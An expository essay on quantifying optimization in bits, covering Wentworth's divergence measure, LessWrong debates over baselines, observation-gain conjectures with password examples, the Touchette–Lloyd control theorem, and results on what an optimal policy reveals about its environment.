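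Suppose a tidy room is worth 3 and an untidy one 0. The goal distribution gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. A robot that succeeds 8 times out of 9 matches this distribution exactly, so its divergence is zero, but the entropy of its results is 0.50 bits. A robot that always succeeds has no entropy and a divergence of 0.17 bits. The second robot's total is lower by 0.33 bits, which equals its advantage in expected utility. Critics later pointed out that this makes the bits as arbitrary as the units of utility. If we double both values, every choice stays the same but the second robot's advantage doubles to 0.67 bits.

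The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested combining a goal with a baseline. An optimizer's score would be the smallest divergence from the baseline that achieves an equally good result, so irrelevant changes would not count. However, Garrabrant's version puts ref first in the divergence, and in that order a robot that always tidies the room would score infinitely many bits.

### Can we do without a baseline?

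A 2023 LessWrong discussion of these measures used another tidying robot as an example. If the room would have been tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot, and the robot reliably tidies it, the robot has done 11 bits of optimization. One participant objected that finding the default distribution was "the entire problem." Saying that a taco is harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley just means that it is less probable there by default, and the measure was supposed to explain that difficulty. The participant also found it strange for an optimizer's power to depend on probabilities in an observer's head.

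The reply was that the 11 bits describe the difference between the world with the robot and the world without it, not uncertainty about the robot. We could test this difference by setting up the same messy room twice and adding the robot only once. This answers the worry about the observer fairly well, but not the worry about the baseline. If we set up the same room every time, it may stay untidy in every trial without a robot. To get a probability of 1/2048, we have to vary something, such as the weather or who visits, and deciding what to vary means choosing the baseline again.

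Daniel C prefers algorithmic entropy, which applies to a single state. It is essentially the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the state. A gas with all its particles in one place has low algorithmic entropy because a short program can print the same coordinates repeatedly. The measure doesn't require choosing a probability distribution, though the length depends somewhat on which universal computer runs the program. Daniel C cites an argument that this dependence is small for realistic computers.

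Algorithmic entropy replaces only part of Wentworth's measure. It measures how ordered a state is, but to find how much of that order is due to an optimizer, we still have to compare the state with what would have happened without the optimizer.

### A few lines of code

One commenter offered an apparent counterexample to the idea that small actions have limited influence. Someone sends a few lines of code to a distant server. The code starts a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which optimizes the whole world. Yet the sender has done little optimization, since the chance of typing those lines at random isn't extremely small by the standards of the video game.

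If there are 64 possible characters, a particular 300-character text has a probability of 2^−1,800 under random typing, which corresponds to 1,800 bits of optimization. Kokotajlo's player sends that many bits in less than a fifth of a second. By the theorem, the sender's bits of optimization can't exceed 1,800 anywhere downstream, however thoroughly the superintelligence rearranges the world.

Wentworth agreed, but replied that so few bits would not also let the sender choose the superintelligence's goal. Suppose that 2^20 of the possible texts, about a million, would start a superintelligence, each with a different goal. Starting one with an unspecified goal takes 1,780 bits, and ensuring that it has a particular goal takes 20 more. In general, if there are N mutually exclusive targets, at least one has a reference probability of 1/N or less. An optimizer that can guarantee whichever target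 is chosen therefore needs log₂ N bits or more for at least one of them.

Twenty bits is only a little more than three characters of text, though. The sender's difficulty is knowing which characters to type, and the bit count doesn't include the work of finding out. Another commenter compared an agent that always outputs a string of zeros with one that needs an enormous computation to find its output, a string of the same length. Measured against random strings, both agents have the same number of bits of optimization.

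### Optimizers along the way

The superintelligence adds nothing to the sender's total because it responds to the code in the same way under opt and ref. If random typing happened to produce the working code, the superintelligence would start up and remake the world then too. Wentworth explained in the thread that the theorem counts only the optimization done by one chosen optimizer, not by others in the environment. We could instead treat the superintelligence as the optimizer and compare its outputs with random ones, which might give a vastly larger number.

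Yudkowsky had noticed a similar ambiguity with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. For its programmers, Deep Blue was a single piece of optimization, but the machine had to optimize each game separately. In Wentworth's terms, if the program is the action, the programmers' bits of optimization across all the games can't exceed the bits in the program, but if the moves are the actions, the total can keep growing as Deep Blue plays more games.

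A commenter called ACrackedPot suspected that an early optimizer could make a later one more effective and so produce extra bits at a distance. One of ACrackedPot's examples can be worked through with 128 equally likely states. The first optimizer moves everything into the lower 64 states, which is one bit of optimization. A later process then merges the lower states in groups of four and the upper states in pairs. The entropy under opt was 1 bit lower than under ref before this process and is 1.5 bits lower afterward, so the first optimizer did make the second more effective at reducing entropy. The KL divergence, however, is still exactly 1 bit, because the first optimizer only doubled the probability of reaching the lower group, and no later merging can increase that ratio.

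Lang raised a harder case, in which an action changes the inner workings of another agent. The other agent then reacts differently under opt and ref, which seems to violate the theorem's assumption. Including the agent's inner workings among the variables fixes this, because its reaction to any given message and internal state is then the same under both. Lang also asked about a bacterium that may or may not divide, depending on what the optimizer does. Variables for the contents of each region of space would cover this case, but the diagram would be far more complicated than one with a variable per bacterium.

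### Improbability, size and harm

Bits of optimization measure how improbable a result would otherwise be, not how big it is. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed. If it is equally likely to be in either position, setting it takes one bit. The second law requires whoever sets it to release only one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat.

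The number of bits also doesn't measure how difficult an outcome is to achieve. In a comment on Wentworth's 2021 post, one reader imagined a wall with 10 rows of 10 cubbyholes, and 10 heavy rocks to put in them. If all arrangements are equally likely at first, filling the top row takes about 44 bits, the same as filling the bottom row, though it is much harder work. The reader also noted that typing 100 digits of one's choice narrows the possibilities far more than acquiring a trillion dollars. The digits come to 332 bits and the fortune to about 40, counting in whole dollars. Wentworth replied that energy and money matter because we could have used them to optimize something else. On that view, the count does reflect the energy and money used, but only if it includes the rest of the world as well as the rocks.

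Harm can also be large when the number of bits is small. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes an AI that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random behavior is safe, but highly competent pursuit of a poorly specified objective is catastrophic. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective would do everything in its power to reach outcomes that may look nothing like the world we know.

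Marklund and colleagues measure the mutual information between what the designer really wants and the objective the AI receives, whereas Wentworth measures divergence from a baseline. By the data processing inequality, a k-bit message to the AI can convey at most k bits about what the designer wants. They argue that a safe objective would need impractically many such bits. This agrees with Wentworth's answer about the few lines of code, but it suggests that choosing a good target could take far more than 20 extra bits, because human preferences are much more complicated than one choice among a million goals.

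## How observing the world changes the count

In the examples so far, the typists, senders and video-game players choose their actions without observing the world first. In 2023 Wentworth posted an example in which observing seems to create a bit of optimization out of nothing. An optimizer sees a random bit O, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a bit A. The outcome Y is A XOR O, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ.

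Under a blind policy, where the action doesn't depend on O, the outcome is a coin flip whatever the action is. A policy that observes O can copy it, which makes the outcome always 0 and gives one bit of optimization. Because O is a coin flip, the copied action is one too. Measured against a baseline of random actions, the action therefore has 0 bits of optimization and the outcome has 1, so the count appears to rise between them.

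It hasn't, because the action A isn't a layer without O, just as the scrambled message wasn't one without its key. The first layer has to contain both A and O. Under ref, the four combinations of A and O are equally likely. Under opt, only the two matching combinations occur, each half the time, so the pair already has one bit of optimization.

The chain rule gives a general formula for this first layer. Suppose that the baseline acts blindly and that the optimizer can't change what it observes. All the divergence then comes from how each chooses its action. The ratio inside the logarithm, P(A | O, opt) / P(A | ref), is the product of P(A | O, opt) / P(A | opt) and P(A | opt) / P(A | ref). The average logarithm of the first factor is the mutual information between the action and the observation, and that of the second is D(A), so

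D(A, O) = D(A) + I(A; O)

If the outcome depends on A and O in the same way under opt and ref, this sum is an upper bound on the bits of optimization in the outcome and in everything after it.

| Policy | Bits in the action alone | Bits shared with the observation | Bits in the first layer | Bits in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the observation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

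Both policies start with one bit, but the blind policy's bit doesn't reach the outcome. If the baseline picks at random among m actions, the sum is at most log₂ m, and a blind policy reaches that maximum by repeating one action. Observing the world first helps the optimizer's bits reach the outcome, but it doesn't raise the maximum.

### How much can one observed bit add?

Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits lets a system perform at most n additional bits of optimization. To study this, he changed how he measured optimization. An actor receives a goal G, a long string of random bits, and chooses actions so that the outcome Y reveals as much of G as possible. The bits of optimization are the maximum mutual information between G and Y over all ways of choosing actions. This is equivalent to a channel's capacity in communication engineering, the most information a sender can transmit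 in one use. Here the observation O is noise that only the sender can see.

This mutual information is again an average of bits of optimization. Here the average is over all goals, and the baseline is the same actor pursuing a randomly chosen goal.

A commenter, Yair Halberstadt, proposed a channel that deletes either every 0 or every 1. A sender who doesn't know which could encode a number n as n ones followed by n zeros, which seemed very wasteful. Another commenter, Alex Mennen, noticed that a channel with finite capacity must limit the length of a message. If every message has N bits, the sender can encode n as n ones and N − n zeros. The receiver can work out n from whichever digits survive, so the sender gains nothing by knowing which digit the channel deletes.

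Wentworth repaired the idea with a channel that delivers a string if its last bit matches O, and otherwise delivers only zeros. A sender who sees O can deliver the string every time, while one who doesn't succeeds half the time. If the string is a million bits long, observing one bit lets the sender deliver about half a million more bits on average.

His final counterexample was a channel that carries a million-bit message only if the sender includes a random 50-bit password. A blind sender has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing the password, so the capacity is about a billionth of a bit. A sender who sees the password can deliver about a million bits. The conjecture is false because observing 50 bits multiplies the capacity by 2^50 instead of adding 50 bits to it.

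Wentworth then asked whether the gain from observing has any limit relative to what a blind actor can do. He guessed that one observed bit could roughly double the capacity and add a little more, since capacity goes from 0 to 1 in the XOR example and doubling 0 gives 0. Another commenter saw no reason to expect a limit. The thread left the question open, but a short calculation supports Wentworth's guess.

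Let C be the blind capacity, and let q be the distribution of outcomes that the best blind sender produces. A standard property of capacity is that no action's outcomes diverge from q by more than C on average. If we also condition on an n-bit observation, the average divergence for that action can rise by at most n, to C + n. A single observation, weighted by its probability, can't contribute more than this whole average. A sighted actor may choose a different action for each of the 2^n observations, so

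sighted capacity ≤ 2^n · (C + n)

For one observed bit, the limit is 2C + 2. The repaired example comes very close to it.

### Where the password's bits go

The password example is consistent with the theorem about distance. The baseline here is random strings of 1,000,050 bits, and the optimizer's goal is to deliver one particular message other than all zeros. If it has only part of the password, it fills in the rest with a fixed guess.

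| Password bits known | Bits in the action alone | Bits shared with the password | Bits in the first layer | Bits in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,050 | 0 | 1,000,050 | 0.0000000009 |
| 30 | 1,000,020 | 30 | 1,000,050 | 0.95 |
| 49 | 1,000,001 | 49 | 1,000,050 | 500,024 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000,050 | 1,000,050 |

Every version starts with the same number of bits, and nearly all of them are lost at the lock unless the password is known, in which case none are. With the password, the outcome has 50 more bits than the message because random typing would also have had to get past the lock.

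The conjecture fails because it compares what two actors achieve, while D(A) + I(A; O) is an upper bound that a blind actor may fall far short of. How much a bit of information adds also depends on which bits the actor already has. Learning the first 30 bits of the password adds less than one bit to the outcome, while learning the last bit adds half a million.

### Are locks a special case?

The LessWrong user dr s thought the password example was something of a cheat, because someone has to build a lock, and if the whole world worked like one, tiny gestures would have enormous effects, as in magic. Another reader replied that small amounts of knowledge often do have large effects. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, make electronics possible, and knowing the right catalyst for the Haber process, which produces ammonia, lets people make large amounts of food and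 explosives.

In dr s's view, those examples are about the laws of nature, while O is part of the state of the world. A chemist who knows the catalyst must still know that a certain tank holds the right ingredients at the right purity. That kind of knowledge has to grow roughly in proportion to the output.

dr s worked through a toy version in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (April 2023). The world is a string of bits that changes by reversible rules, which never erase information. A simple lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. It can't just copy one bit over another, because that would erase the old value.

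Specifying the lock takes four addresses for every bit it controls. In a world of about a billion bits, each address is 30 bits long, so writing out a lock that controls a million bits takes 120 million bits. However, the instructions are repetitive, and a loop could express them in about 140 bits. dr s concluded that one observed bit can allow any amount of optimization, provided that the actor knows the rules and the world is already set up to respond.

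This is a good reason to expect few locks in nature, though it doesn't give a number. In the reversible world, "lost" bits are missing only from the target. Reversible rules preserve every bit of optimization in the world as a whole, so after a wrong guess the bits are still in the undelivered message. Wentworth considered looking for a limit that covers the whole world, including the agent, but saw no way to make it informative, because the world then includes the agent's policy and so trivially shares all of the policy's information.

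### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Control theory already had a result much like Wentworth's conjecture. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), studied devices that try to reduce a system's entropy, either blindly or after measuring its state. Let X be the state before the device acts, A its action and Y the state afterward. The reduction in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y), satisfies

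ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind) + I(X; A)

Each bit of information about the state therefore buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond the best blind result.

For the proof, consider only the occasions on which a sighted policy takes one particular action. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind policy that always takes this action would do, starting from a narrower distribution of states. Its entropy reduction there can't exceed the best blind result. Averaging over actions gives

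H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ ΔH(best blind)

Replacing H(Y | A) with H(Y), which is at least as large, keeps the inequality true. Adding I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A) to both sides then gives the theorem.

One of their examples is the same as the XOR case. The device can leave a bit alone or flip it. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so the device can't remove any entropy without observing the bit. Measuring a random bit perfectly allows a reduction of exactly one bit. If the measurement is wrong 10 percent of the time, the device gains 0.531 bits of information and removes the same amount of entropy. They also consider chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties keep growing. If every available action adds at least λ bits of entropy per step, a controller has to observe at least λ bits per step to stop the entropy from rising.

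*Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, uses a guessing game. A computer picks a random five-bit string and a player submits a guess. If they match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise, it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. Without seeing the computer's string, the player can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit. This happens when the string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111 and the player always guesses 11111.

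| What the player sees | Entropy of the output | Entropy reduction | Information the theorem requires | Information the player uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| First four bits | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 4 |
| All five bits | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

An observer who sees only that the entropy fell by 2.17 bits can correctly conclude that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, though the player actually has 4.

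The best blind result in the table comes from a different starting distribution than the one the player faces, because the blind term has to be the maximum over all starting distributions. Touchette and Lloyd explained in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) that this maximum is needed because each action of a sighted policy works on a narrower distribution than the original.

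The same detail reconciles the theorem with the password example. Suppose that a wrong guess leaves a million random bits in place, while the correct password replaces them with a fixed message. A sighted actor uses 50 bits of information to remove a million bits of entropy. A blind actor with the same start removes about a billionth of a bit. But the theorem uses the best blind result from any possible start, including one in which the password is certain to be a particular string. A blind actor who always types that string also removes a million bits, so the theorem allows the sighted actor up to 1,000,050. The limit of one extra bit removed per bit of information therefore holds here only in comparison with a blind actor who always types the right password.

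### Measuring the distance to a goal

Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, because a system can fail predictably. In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the theory of agents, proved a version of the theorem for policies that aim at a goal distribution. In this version, a policy's shortfall is the KL divergence of the goal distribution from the distribution of actual outcomes. When the goal is certain success, the shortfall is log₂(1/s), where s is the chance of success.

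Suppose it rains half the time, and someone succeeds if they go out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it doesn't. Staying at home counts as failure. A blind policy, which can't depend on the weather, succeeds at most half the time, so it falls short by 1 bit. A policy that always succeeds falls short by 0 bits, and the new theorem implies that its actions share at least 1 bit of information with the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem doesn't imply that any information is needed here, because always staying at home also removes all the entropy from the outcome.

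For perfect policies, the result follows from Wentworth's theorem. The reference is a "blurred" policy, which uses each action as often as the sighted policy does but ignores the observation. D(A) is then zero, so the first layer has exactly I(A; X) bits, and the outcome can't have more. Since the sighted outcomes match the goal, the blurred policy falls short of it by at most I(A; X). The best blind policy does at least as well as the blurred one, so the same bound applies to it.

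The general theorem adds a correction for policies that miss the goal slightly. In the umbrella example, we can avoid the correction by comparing the chances of success directly. Someone who succeeds 99 percent of the time must have at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather.

Here the blind policy faces the same starting distribution as the sighted one, which changes the value of knowing the password. A blind sender succeeds with probability 2^−50, falling short by 50 bits, while a sighted sender always succeeds and shares 50 bits of information with the password. By this measure, knowing the password is worth exactly 50 bits, however long the message is. Something close to Wentworth's conjecture is therefore true: an observation of n bits can't guarantee success if the best blind policy falls short by more than n bits.

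The Dovetail work also gives a procedure for calculating the best blind result. The procedure starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly adjusts their probabilities, with a known limit on the remaining error. This is usually easier than the search over every possible starting distribution that the older theorem requires.

### What an optimal policy reveals

These results concern information about the current state of the world, but an agent also needs to know what its actions do. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much information an optimal policy contains about the effects of actions. Their environment has n states and m possible actions in each. Each action has some probability of leading to each possible next state, and an observer initially considers every set of these probabilities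 equally likely. Rewards depend only on the state, and the agent's policy assigns one fixed action to each state.

An observer who learns which policy is optimal gains exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. For a robot in a building of n = 10 rooms with m = 4 possible moves in each, that is 20 bits. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximizes total reward over a fixed period, discounted total reward or long-run average reward.

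The proof has two parts. First, almost every environment has a single best policy, because a tie would require an exact numerical coincidence. Second, each of the m^n policies is best in an equal share of environments. This is because if one policy is best in an environment, swapping the effects of the actions on which it differs from another policy makes that other policy best. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/m^n of the total, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

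This is also the number of bits of optimization in the policy if the baseline picks one of the m^n policies at random. For an optimal agent in this setting, every bit that distinguishes its policy from a random one is information about the environment. That information is only partial, since the transition probabilities are real numbers and would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly.

The result assumes that the observer's initial ignorance is symmetric between actions. It covers only agents that are exactly optimal, see the full state, never randomize and have no memory. Harwood and colleagues hope to extend it to policies that are only nearly optimal, which would make it more relevant to real systems. The result does not specify how an agent stores the information, so both a lookup table with the right entries and an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world can satisfy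 it.
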